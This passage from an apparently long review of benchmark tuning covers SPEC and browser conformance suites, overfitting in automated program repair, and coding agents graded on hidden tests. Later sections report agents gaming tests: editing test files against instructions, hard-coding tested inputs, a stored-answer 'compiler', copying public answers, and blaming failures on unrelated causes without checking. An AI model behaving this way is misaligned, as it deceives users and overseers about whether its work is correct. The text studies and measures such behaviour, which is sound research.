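If a method meets both tests, or neither, the committee consults a list of subjective indicators. Preconditions too specific to occur in real programs count against a method, while acceptance into a community-supported open-source compiler counts in its favour.

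Test A works well against the crudest tuning. It would catch a compiler that recognises a SPEC program by name, or one that stores ready-made SPEC output, the speed equivalent of the leap-year lookup table. Its third part covers SPEC's complaint about xalancbmk, but a breach is harder to prove because a compiler's source code doesn't show where its author got an idea. An eqntott trick that worked only on near-copies of eqntott would probably fail Test B and go to the committee. Cache blocking would pass easily, as it should.

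Test B is weak because it sets no limit on how much more the benchmark gains than other code. A method that triples the speed of a SPEC program and speeds up one piece of other code by 2% meets the test. That piece can also be a small part of a program. If it accounts for 5% of the running time, a 1.75% improvement to it saves less than 0.1% overall. A manufacturer can also try a method on thousands of programs and submit the best result. This is the kind of selection that inflates pass rates, although SPEC can at least rerun the submitted program.

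SPEC also explicitly lets testers run the benchmarks as often as they like to find the compiler settings, or flags, that give the best score. In 1993 one manufacturer set 18 parameters for a single program and used a different combination for each of the 20 programs in the suite. SPEC now limits such tuning in its "base" score, for which all programs in the same language within a suite must share one set of flags. A combination that suits only one program will tend to lower the others' scores. In the optional "peak" score, testers may still choose flags for each program separately. The base score is therefore more relevant to a customer who compiles with ordinary settings.

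The choice of programs probably limits tuning to the benchmark as much as the rules do. *SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) says the committee rejected candidates that spent most of their time in a few functions, as eqntott had. It rejected llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, partly because the portable version spent 95% of its time in one inefficient loop. Many of the chosen programs run on several inputs, so a trick fitted to one input may not speed up the others. There are also more programs, so speeding up one of them raises the score less. Doubling the speed of one program raised the score by 12% in the six-program integer suite of SPEC92, but raises it by only 5% in the 14-program integer throughput suite of CPU 2026.

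SPEC also replaces its benchmark programs. According to *SPEC CPU2026* (2026), only 9 of the new suite's 38 distinct programs share a name with one in CPU 2017, and even those have new code and inputs. Under its timetable, SPEC stops publishing CPU 2017 results on its website six months after the new suite's release. But by then, CPU 2017 had been a fixed target for nine years.

### Conformance suites as targets

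A public score on a conformance suite is a claim about correctness. The US Department of Defense, which commissioned the programming language Ada, used such a suite to decide which compilers counted as Ada compilers. Some tests were programs that checked their own results. Others contained deliberate errors that the compiler had to reject, so a compiler could not pass by accepting everything. By the end of the 1980s, the suite had more than 4,000 tests.

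Certificates expired, and the government reissued the suite every year or so in the 1980s, adding tests and withdrawing faulty ones. Vendors therefore couldn't tune a compiler to one version of the suite and then stop. But they received each version before they had to pass it, so they could still tune their compilers to the new tests.

Passing the Ada validation suite showed that a compiler handled a broad range of the language, which was useful to know when many products implemented only parts of it. It did not show that the compiler was usable. The first translator to pass, New York University's Ada/ED in 1983, was far too slow for production work, and the government later commissioned a separate suite to measure performance. The validation reports also explicitly did not guarantee that a compiler was free of other departures from the standard.

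The Acid tests for web browsers were much smaller and far better known. Acid2, which the Web Standards Project published in 2005, was a single page that showed a smiling face if the browser handled a set of layout rules correctly. Acid3 followed in March 2008 with 100 small tests and a score anyone could see by opening the page. Within four weeks, the developers of Opera and of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, had both announced perfect scores. That was too little time to repair a browser's general handling of web standards, and Acid3's author had never intended it as a full conformance suite.

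The last few points mattered little to users. Internet Explorer 9 scored 95 when Microsoft released it in 2011, mainly because it lacked a font format and an animation feature that few websites used. Later that year the test's author removed some checks on features that were likely to change, and the unchanged browser then scored 100. As the standards changed, later versions of Chrome, Firefox and Safari dropped below 100 again, although they were better browsers than those that had passed.

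Since 2024 Apple has let other companies use their own browser engines on iPhones in the European Union, provided that the engine passes 90% of Web Platform Tests, a suite that browser makers share, and 80% of Test262, the conformance suite for JavaScript. This is a reasonable minimum, since an engine that fails half the tests will break many websites. A score just above the threshold is much less informative, because some topics, such as old text encodings, account for a very large number of the around two million checks in Web Platform Tests. An engine can gain many points from a feature that few pages need and still fail on something that most pages use. Ladybird's developers reported that their new browser passed 90% of Web Platform Tests in 2025, before they had released even an alpha version for general use. Developers of AI-built parsers and engines now use the same suites as targets.

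### What tuning achieved and what went unnoticed

Tuning to a public target has done a lot of good. Browser makers who had disagreed for years about page layout converged on behaviour that Acid2 tested, and web developers could then rely on it. Shared tests also settle what a vague passage in a standard means, because every implementer sees the same expected answer. Mashey conjectured that SPEC had encouraged better compiler technology, and cache blocking supports that view. While preparing benchmarks, Madhav and colleagues tested candidate programs across many systems, found bugs in both the programs and compilers, and sent fixes back to the original projects. The problem is treating the final score as a measurement after everyone has spent years working to raise it.

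These cases don't show how common gaming was, because people found them by looking at something suspicious. Mashey understood that engineers from Motorola and IBM, which made competing processors, had found the eqntott fault, and he warned that sometimes only the generated machine code shows what a compiler is doing. SPEC has no independent auditors, and its rules state that it assumes testers are honest. SPEC (2023) lists one of the Intel results with a date in March 2023, more than ten months before the warning note appeared.

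The known cases are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. A trick that sped up one benchmark program by 5% would raise the score on a 14-program suite by about a third of a percent, and no competitor would bother to investigate. Gaming is even harder to notice in conformance suites, since a special case in the code produces no suspicious jump in speed. Estimating how often gaming happens requires running a second set of tests on all the software, including software nobody suspects.

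## Program repair experiments with a second, independent test suite

Researchers have used a second, independent test suite to check automated program repair. A repair tool takes a faulty program that fails a test suite and changes the code until every test passes. Every patch the tool delivers therefore has a public pass rate of 100%, and the second suite can measure how reliable that figure is.

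A code change that passes every available test is a plausible patch. It is correct only if the repaired program also meets its specification. Bug reports rarely come with a full specification, so researchers often use the developer's fix as a stand-in. *ComPass* (2026), for example, counts a plausible patch as correct if it is equivalent to the developer's intended fix, and as overfitting otherwise. This rule is sometimes too strict, because a specification can allow more than one behaviour.

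### How GenProg searches for a patch

Many of these experiments use GenProg, a repair tool for C programs. It runs the evolutionary search loop described earlier, but makes its random edits mainly to statements that run only in failing tests. An edit can delete a statement, replace it, or add another after it. GenProg scores each candidate by a weighted count of the tests it passes, and stops when a candidate passes them all or time runs out.

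GenProg copies statements from elsewhere in the same program instead of writing new ones, on the theory that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes some of GenProg's early fixes. In one project, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another, the tests limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. The collection also describes an evolutionary experiment in which one candidate deleted the files containing the expected outputs, after which the scoring code gave every candidate a perfect score. More tests of the same kind would not have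 helped in any of these cases, because the oracles accepted useless output.

### Patches that deleted the feature

GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the 414 patches behind that figure in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Only 110 gave the right output on the tests GenProg had used to accept them.

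The other 304 patches passed because of faults in the test scripts. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, where 0 means success. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran it on the patched version. A patch that broke PHP could therefore also break the script in a way that the harness counted as a pass.

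Of the 110 plausible patches, 5 were correct, and those five repaired 2 of the 105 defects. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 were equivalent to a single deletion or an early exit. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. In libtiff, the patches removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code.

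Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality, to see how simple a tool could match these results. It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. GenProg's evolutionary search therefore did no better on these defects than systematic deletion.

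The researchers then repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason it found no correct patches is that it could not build most of them. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could have built only 3 of those patches. The test score also gave little guidance, because most of the faulty programs failed just one test, so a partial fix scored no better than the original program.

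### Two suites for 998 student bugs

Qi and colleagues had to read each patch and work out what was wrong with it. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used a hidden suite instead, which is quicker and leaves less to the researcher's judgement. Their data set, IntroClass, contains 998 faulty versions of six short C programs that students wrote for an introductory course. One program finds the median of three numbers, for example, and another counts the syllables in a string. The instructor's own solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. Each program has two suites:

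- The instructor's suite has 6 to 9 tests per program. The instructor wrote them from the assignment, dividing the inputs into classes and taking one from each.
- The generated suite has 6 to 10 tests per program. A tool called KLEE analysed the instructor's solution to find inputs that would take every branch, and the researchers added tests by hand where it failed.

In the main experiment, the instructor's suite was public and the generated suite was hidden. The researchers ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, a simpler tool that tries single random edits, on the 778 versions that passed at least one of the instructor's tests and failed at least one. Each tool received 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the public tests and made 20 attempts per version at each setting, for 62,240 attempts per tool. The researchers then ran the hidden suite on every patch that passed all the tests the tool had received.

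GenProg patched about 60% of the programs at least once. On average, its patches passed 68.7% of the hidden tests and TrpAutoRepair's passed 72.1%, so the gaps between public and hidden pass rates were about 31 and 28 percentage points. When a program already passed most of its tests before repair, the tools were as likely to break hidden tests as to fix them.

One student's median function shows how this happens. It returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Smith and colleagues swapped the suites for this case, so GenProg repaired the function using the generated tests. One of its patches returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six public tests has a second number smaller than the first. Its inputs are 2, 0 and 1, so the correct answer is the third number. The patch therefore passed all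 six tests, although it returns 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. With a different random seed, GenProg added a last line that returned the third number if no earlier rule had applied.

| Version | Public tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Orderings of three different numbers handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's function | 5/6 | 6/7 | 5 of 6 |
| First patch | 6/6 | 5/7 | 4 of 6 |
| Second patch | 6/6 | 7/7 | 6 of 6 |

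The second patch is correct for every input. The equality checks that remain in it, which Smith and colleagues call incorrect, are right because when two of three numbers are equal, the median is the repeated value. The two patches had the same public pass rate, so the random seed could have determined whether a user received a correct function or one worse than the original.

The students had been tuning to the instructor's tests too. They could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and after each submission a grading system told them how many tests they had passed, but not what the tests were. Their final programs also failed hidden tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. People who see only a score can therefore still write programs that do considerably worse on hidden tests than on the scored ones. However, the experiment doesn't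 show how much of that gap came from tuning, because every student saw a score, and beginners who never saw one would also have left bugs in their programs.

### Other repair methods and real software

Repair tools that calculate their repairs overfit, as do those that edit code at random. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, studied Angelix and three related methods. Angelix picks a suspect expression and works out what value it would need to have for the tests to pass. A constraint solver then builds a new expression that gives those values and stays as close as possible to the old one. For example, if x is 1, y is 2 and the expression has to equal 1, both `x` and `y - x` would work. If the original was `x - y`, Angelix chooses `y - x` because it keeps the minus sign, but the test doesn't show that the programmer meant `y - x`.

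On IntroClass, 61 of Angelix's 81 patches (75%) failed at least one hidden test, and the rates for the other three methods were 80–90%. Le and colleagues also used programs from Codeforces, a programming contest site where contestants can see one test suite and the organisers keep another private. On these programs, 54% of Angelix's patches failed the organisers' tests, and the rates for the other methods were 68–87%.

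Student and contest programs are tiny, but *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues, 2020) tested four tools on 357 bugs that developers had made in five Java projects. At least one tool produced a patch for 106 of the bugs. The researchers built hidden test suites from generated tests and some handwritten ones, and reached their coverage target for 71 of the 106 bugs. Those suites had a median of 648 tests. On average, 74.1% of the patches failed at least one hidden test, ranging from 53.9% for the best tool to 86.2% for the worst.

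The average patch passed around 96% of the hidden tests, so the gap in pass rates was only about 4 percentage points. This is much smaller than the gap for the student programs, but the faulty versions had already passed 98.3% of the hidden tests before any repair. Most tests of a large program are unrelated to any particular bug, so the gap can be small even when a high proportion of patches are wrong. Motwani and colleagues also compared each program's hidden pass rate before and after repair, using the best patch each tool found for each bug. Of these 137 patches, 48 raised the rate, 50 left it unchanged and 39 lowered it.

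### Errors that the hidden tests missed

A hidden suite is also finite, so it will let some wrong patches through. Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025) measured how many in *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*. For each IntroClass program, they wrote a formal specification that software can check. They then used Pex, a bug-finding tool, to search each patched program for an input that would violate the specification. Whenever Pex found one, they ran the original patch on that input to confirm the failure.

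They applied this method to the Angelix patches that Le and colleagues had published. After removing duplicates, they had 2,120 patches, of which 422 passed all the tests in both IntroClass suites. Pex found errors in 342 (81%) of those 422.

That percentage would probably not hold for other programs. Most of the wrong patches were for the program that finds the smallest of four numbers, where 272 of 283 were wrong, compared with about half for the program that finds the median. Many of the patches were also different repairs of the same student's code. But these programs are only a few lines long and have 13 to 18 tests each, which is a lot of testing per line by most standards. Pex also searches within limits and can miss errors, so the overfitting rates that Le and colleagues reported are probably too low.

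### What more tests fixed

Studies disagree on how much a better public test suite improves a repair tool's patches. Smith and colleagues found that patches passed more hidden tests when the tools received more of the instructor's tests. Later studies found much less benefit. On IntroClass, Angelix's overfitting rate was 84% when it received a quarter of the tests and still 75% when it received all of them. On the Java bugs, patches got very slightly better with larger suites but very slightly worse with higher coverage.

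Tests written by people mostly led to better patches than generated tests did. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, patches built with the instructor's tests passed a far larger share of the generated tests than patches built with the generated tests passed of the instructor's tests. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the two sets of patches were scored on different hidden tests, and the instructor's tests may be harder to pass. Motwani and colleagues also found that tests written by developers usually led to better patches. In Le and colleagues' study, Angelix did about equally well with either kind, but another method's overfitting rose from 80% with the instructor's tests to 95% with the generated ones.

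Zemín and colleagues added far more tests, usually by taking every input within a small range. For the median program, the smaller set of added tests contained all 125 triples of whole numbers from −2 to 2. A correct reference program supplied the expected answers. The table shows how many patches each tool produced and how many passed the Pex tests.

| Public suite | Nopol: patches (correct) | Angelix: patches (correct) | GenProg: patches (correct) |
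|---|---|---|---|
| Both IntroClass suites | 32 (6) | 89 (23) | 127 (30) |
| With 100 or more extra tests per program | 8 (6) | 36 (33) | 256 (10) |
| With 1,000 or more extra tests per program | 8 (6) | 20 (16) | 193 (11) |

For Nopol, which repairs faulty conditions, the first addition of tests removed 24 of the 26 wrong patches and none of the correct ones. Angelix did even better at first, with 10 more correct patches and only 3 wrong ones. The larger addition later slowed it down so much that it ran out of time on 69 programs and lost half of its correct patches. Even at its best, Angelix correctly repaired fewer than one in ten of the programs it attempted. Extra tests made a plausible patch much more trustworthy, but as in Qi and colleagues' rerun of GenProg, they could not make a tool find repairs beyond its ability.

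GenProg produced twice as many patches with the larger suite as with the smaller one, even though any patch that passes the larger suite would also have passed the smaller one. Zemín and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of its search. But 67 of its median programs supposedly passed all 125 triples, which cover every possible ordering and every kind of tie, yet none was correct. A fault in the test scripts, like those Qi and colleagues had found, seems at least as likely an explanation.

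### Language models that write the patch and the test

Unlike these older tools, a language model can read the bug report and write its own test from it. Several repair systems then use that test to choose or revise the patch. Ahmed and colleagues measured overfitting in this setup on 449 issues from real Python projects, using the revision loop described earlier. The model-written test served as the public suite. The hidden suite combined the official tests, which came from the developers' own fix, with older tests that should still pass.

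Among the first patches that passed the model-written test, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's (58 of 176) failed the hidden suite. After the loop revised the patches that had failed the model-written test, the overall rates rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. Claude's loop worked on 220 issues, for a net gain of only five solved issues after subtracting two that it broke.

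In one example, Django's administration pages showed JSON data in Python's notation. The model-written test checked one simple value. The revised code passed that test, but it replaced any value that could not be written as JSON with an empty placeholder. The official test required such values to appear.

Ahmed and colleagues then hid the model-written test from the model during revision. The table shows how many of the patches that passed after revision still failed the hidden suite.

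| What the model could see | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The test and diagnostic details | 14 of 22 (64%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Diagnostic details only | 13 of 18 (72%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Only whether the test had passed | 8 of 14 (57%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Hiding everything about the tests from the model led to fewer wrong patches but also fewer right ones, and the numbers are too small for the differences between the percentages to mean much. The repair loop still kept whichever patch passed the tests, so a wrong patch could get through even if the model had never seen them.

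When the official tests were revealed instead, only 5.8% of Claude's patches that passed them, and 11.3% of GPT-4o's, failed the older tests. These rates look much better than the earlier ones but aren't comparable with them, because no hidden test of the new behaviour remained, and a patch that merely imitated the official answers would have counted as a success. Ahmed and colleagues put the resulting gain in solved issues at only around 3%.

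Both models are old, and newer ones write correct patches more often. That should lower the overfitting rate if the tests stay the same, but these figures can't show by how much. The more recent evidence comes from related experiments. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used 619 tasks to examine whether tests written by coding agents could separate correct patches from incorrect ones. The configuration best at catching incorrect patches caught 88.57% of them but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. A loop that revises code until such a test passes would often change code that was already correct.

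The AI reviewers that many teams now use can also accept plausible patches that are wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models, each at three levels of effort, review 90 patches that agents had written for Django. All the patches had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports. They classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS* (2026), which reject about a fifth of the passing patches from leading agents. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests, but even the best combination of model and effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Across all nine combinations, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones.

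Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews code in this way, though the results are not favourable to such tools. A more serious problem, which *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) found on the same benchmark, is that hidden tests can require details that the task never stated. Shen and colleagues judged that this might apply to 32 of their 55 wrong patches. In the full sample, Opus and Haiku, the largest and smallest of the three models, accepted significantly fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. Without those 32 patches, the difference between effort levels was no longer statistically significant for any model.

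## Experiments with coding agents given visible tests and graded on hidden ones

A repair tool changes a few lines of a program that mostly works. Coding agents also write whole programs from a specification, running a public test suite as they go. Researchers have also graded these programs on hidden suites, but the results are harder to interpret because a large program can fail hidden tests for many more reasons than a small fix can.

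### Thirty programs written from a specification

SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 30 tasks. Each gives the agent a written specification, starter code with placeholder functions, and a public test suite. The smallest task is a JSON parser, which takes about 1,500 lines in the researchers' reference version. The largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

A task has 59 public tests and 93 hidden ones on average. Each public test exercises one feature, and the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the public tests join two tables, group rows and filter the groups in separate queries, while a hidden test can combine all three in one query. According to the specification, users will combine features this way. The reference version passes both suites, so a perfect score is possible.

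The researchers tested three agent programs: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they ran with models from several other companies. Each worked inside one of three outer search loops. AIDE branches out from the best version so far, Linear delivers its last version, and Autoresearch delivers its highest-scoring version.

Over about 2,000 runs, nearly every combination of agent and loop passed almost all the public tests, so public pass rates barely distinguished them. Hidden pass rates differed widely. For Claude Code, the gap between public and hidden pass rates was between 43 and 48 percentage points with all three loops. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE, so no loop was safest for every agent.

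The largest gaps between public and hidden pass rates were on the largest programs. No gap exceeded 21 points when the reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every public test and no hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues fitted a trend to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

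The trend is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Larger programs were also tested more thinly. Tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 public tests on average and those over 25,000 lines had 54, or roughly one test per 100 lines of reference code for the small programs and one per 840 for the large ones. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from public suites that covered less of the program, and a developer who wrote more tests for a larger program might see the gap grow more slowly with size.

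### What more search and more public tests changed

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after every step and found that longer searches did not close it, as they would if agents began with brittle code and improved it later. The typical gap for Codex and Claude Code grew late in the search, and the gap in the worst tenth of runs often grew too. Autoresearch's typical gap stayed flatter but never reached zero.

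A search that selects programs by public pass rate can discard better work. In the AIDE run that produced the fake C compiler, the agent had earlier written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the public tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE instead selected the 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the public tests and 0% of the hidden ones.

More search also doesn't help once a program passes all the visible tests. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a loop that revised programs after they failed visible functional or security tests. In one set of 55 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed every visible test on its first attempt, so the loop changed nothing, yet five of the programs failed hidden tests. Across the methods compared, 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden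 ones. One of the failing programs was a web-address checker that mishandled addresses with deeply nested subdomains.

Zhao and colleagues then added tests to the public suites, first tests that combined features and then combinations about as hard as the hidden ones. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 when the agent could see tests of combinations. In the C compiler task it rose by 25 points, and in several others it barely changed. They argue that extra tests help an agent that could have combined the features but had no sign that they were failing together, and that when the combinations are hard to implement, the agent struggles to satisfy a larger set of conflicting demands.

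That is plausible, but the database result rests on only 11 hidden tests. Each is worth 9 points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. A harder public suite can also narrow the gap between public and hidden pass rates by lowering the public rate, even if the program does no better on the hidden tests.

### How much of the gap is gaming

Even if the hidden tests add no new requirements, a program may pass fewer of them than of the visible tests because combining features is harder than implementing them separately. The gap is therefore not necessarily the "reward hacking" that Zhao and colleagues call it. Suppose an honest programmer writes features that all pass their own visible tests but each fail in 10% of other uses. If each hidden test uses four features and their faults are independent, the program passes 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the hidden tests, which leaves a 34-point gap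 without any reward hacking.

The SQL database that passed only 35% of its hidden tests is one such case. Its separate code for joining, grouping and filtering shared no record of which columns a query had produced. One hidden test joined a table of employees to a table of departments and then grouped the result by a column from the joined table, but the grouping code could not find that column. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately hacking, and deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected.

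Of the 299 hidden tests for the C compiler, 61 check that it rejects invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, rather than testing combinations. The 46 public tests cover features of valid programs, so a compiler that handled every valid program correctly but accepted every invalid one would have a gap of about 20 points. The tests are fair, because a C compiler must reject invalid code, but an agent whose compiler doesn't may simply have overlooked the requirement. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude's C Compiler separately, and most of the hidden tests it failed were of this kind.

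SpecBench's gap is good evidence of how far a public pass rate can overstate correctness on larger programs. It measures test overfitting, and gaming is only a small part of that. Zhao and colleagues concede that their hidden suites are finite, so a small gap does not prove a program correct. Researchers would need agents to write the same programs without access to the public tests to measure the harm done by the tuning itself. Those programs would show how many hidden tests an agent fails because the task is hard.

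### Agents that build other agents

A small experiment within another benchmark, *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), made that comparison. The benchmark asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten tasks, the coding agent built an agent from scratch, given a written requirement and two example cases, and could submit versions for scoring on those cases. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases, which included requirements that the examples had left out. A language model marked the results from 0 to 100 against a list derived from the written requirement.

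Eleven of the 50 runs on these tasks ended development with a score of at least 90. Their finished agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with 11.2 across all 50 runs, so picking runs with near-perfect development scores was no better than picking runs at random.

One of the eleven had the answers to its two example cases written into the code, but many of the failures overall were more basic. Of 270 hidden executions the researchers traced, 157 (58.1%) scored zero because they failed basic validity checks, nearly always by stopping with an error or running out of time. A program that works on two inputs and crashes on the next six has overfitted in the broad sense, but the most likely reason is that the agent that wrote it had too little evidence that anything was wrong.

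Wang, Qian and colleagues varied the number of example cases for two of the tasks and ran each setting three times. The table shows the average score on the hidden cases.

| Task | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Turning documents into slides | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

Visible tests did far more good than harm in this experiment, because the builders delivered almost no working software without them. The fall from 33.5 to 15.2 could mean that more visible tests encouraged overfitting, but three runs are too few to tell.

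The five optimisation tasks give cleaner evidence that tuning inflates scores. Builders tuned a working agent against an existing benchmark, and the researchers drew the visible and hidden cases from the same pool, so the hidden ones were not designed to be harder. The selected versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. On the PinchBench benchmark, two DeepSeek models had their agents search each task for keywords and follow instructions prepared for the kinds of task the models had seen. One of these agents gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones. A keyword rule like this could still be an honest attempt at a general method.

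Visible tests can also fail to test the requested product at all. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a reusable library of table components for web pages, and the tests ran on a demonstration page. In some runs, the page contained its own copy of the features instead of using the library. When the researchers disabled the library in one of these runs, the page still passed all 29 tests. In a run where the page did use the library, disabling it made 12 of the 29 tests fail. This check requires no hidden tests, but whoever runs it must know which part of the program is supposed to provide the features.

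### When the agent writes its own tests

Many users give an agent no tests and rely on it to write its own. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, examined how far passing such tests can be trusted. They took 73 features from the histories of real software projects and divided each into 2 to 10 stages, with the agent extending its own earlier code at every stage. The agent received one specification at a time and never learned its results on the hidden tests.

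Overall, 50.4% of stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour. The rate was 52.7% when the agent's last test run had passed and 45.2% when it had failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten agents, the rates were 68.6% and 68.1%, so the result of its last test run was almost no help in predicting whether a stage would pass the hidden tests.

Errors carried over from earlier stages explain many of the failures, but they don't explain why the agent's own tests were so uninformative. The hidden pass rate was about 70% after a successful stage and 23% after a failed one. In each group, when the agent's own tests had passed, the hidden pass rate was only one or two points above the group's overall figure.

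A likelier reason is that an agent can put the same misreading into both the code and the test. Even when the agent's tests exercised every stated criterion, only 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests. Of 239 failures in which the self-tests had covered everything and passed, and the preceding stage had not failed, over half came from faulty logic or a misread specification. In a sample of 60 failures, the first expectation that the agent violated was stated in the specifications or followed from them in 46 cases, and followed from the existing code in the other 14, so unfair hidden tests do not explain most of the failures.

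In 321 of the 367 cases where the agents' own tests failed, the agents said the failure was unrelated to their changes or predated them. They had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321 cases.

### Tests that contradict the specification

None of these designs cleanly separates gaming from honest failure. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making it impossible to pass honestly. They altered tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the specification. For a function meant to recognise prime numbers, for instance, an altered test might require it to return false for 7. They told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any program that passed the altered tests had therefore violated the specification.

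GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench bug-fixing tasks that had been made impossible by changing one expected answer in the tests, but only 2.9% of programming-contest problems altered in the same way. Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite being told not to, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 also wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases. Making the test files read-only prevented the edits but not the other methods. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.

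These rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on ordinary work. The agents here could only cheat or fail, whereas an agent that can pass honestly has less reason to cheat. The rates also count only successful cheating, so a model that tries to cheat and fails appears honest.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting when agents game tests, using contest problems that mostly had honest solutions. Agents could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers kept up to ten other tests per problem hidden, checked the test files for edits, had language models judge the code, and reviewed suspicious cases by hand.

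Across three agents and 154 problems, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. In seven of them, the agent had gamed the tests. Four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The other three were heuristics, incomplete methods that happened to suit the tests, such as solving small cases properly and printing 0 for large ones. But five of the seven gamed solutions came from nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the other 145 problems, which were clearly stated, nine solutions passed only the visible tests, and only two of those were gamed.

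Hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions to clearly stated problems passed every visible and hidden test, because the hidden tests were drawn at random from the same poorly distributed collection as the visible ones. In other cases, an agent hard-coded answers to a few tests but still failed the visible suite, so the hard-coding did not show up as a pass on the visible tests and a failure on the hidden ones.

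The language-model judges did better. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the clear problems and, as far as the researchers could tell, missed no cheating, though they had read only a sample of the solutions that no detector had flagged. Contest problems are short, which probably helps. On impossible tasks created by Zhong and colleagues, such judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

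### The dispute over stronger models

Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, measuring strength by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) found in *Chasing the Public Score* that stronger models exploited a public score more often.

AgentPressureBench consists of 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions. The agent writes code that trains a model and predicts answers for a public set of examples. It can open the file containing the true answers to that set. A simulated user reports the public score after each round and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds. A separate private set shows whether the predictions have improved. Thirteen models attempted every task three times, and a language-model judge looked for code that used the public answers as a shortcut, usually by copying them into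 the predictions or training on them.

The judge found this in 403 of the 1,326 runs, including at least one run on every task. Chen and colleagues ranked the models by their best private scores and by how often they exploited the public answers, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

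The two results are compatible because they measure different things. When every model passes nearly all the public tests, the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden pass rate, so saying that stronger models have smaller gaps is close to saying that they write better programs. Chen and colleagues instead counted instances of one kind of behaviour, regardless of how well the program otherwise worked.

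Two runs show that exploiting the tests is different from having a large gap between public and private scores. On a task that converts written Russian into its spoken form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers and scored 100% on the public set and 97% on the private one. This was exploitation, but the gap was only 3 points. The SQL database had a gap of 65 points with no deliberate exploit. A stronger model could easily produce fewer programs with large gaps like the database's and more runs that exploit the tests with little gap, as in the Russian task.

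Exploiting the tests also took less code in AgentPressureBench, where an agent could copy a column of answers in a line or two, than in SpecBench, where the fake compiler took 2,900 lines. SpecBench agents also had a specification to satisfy. In AgentPressureBench, the user asked for a higher public score, and by default nothing forbade using the answers.

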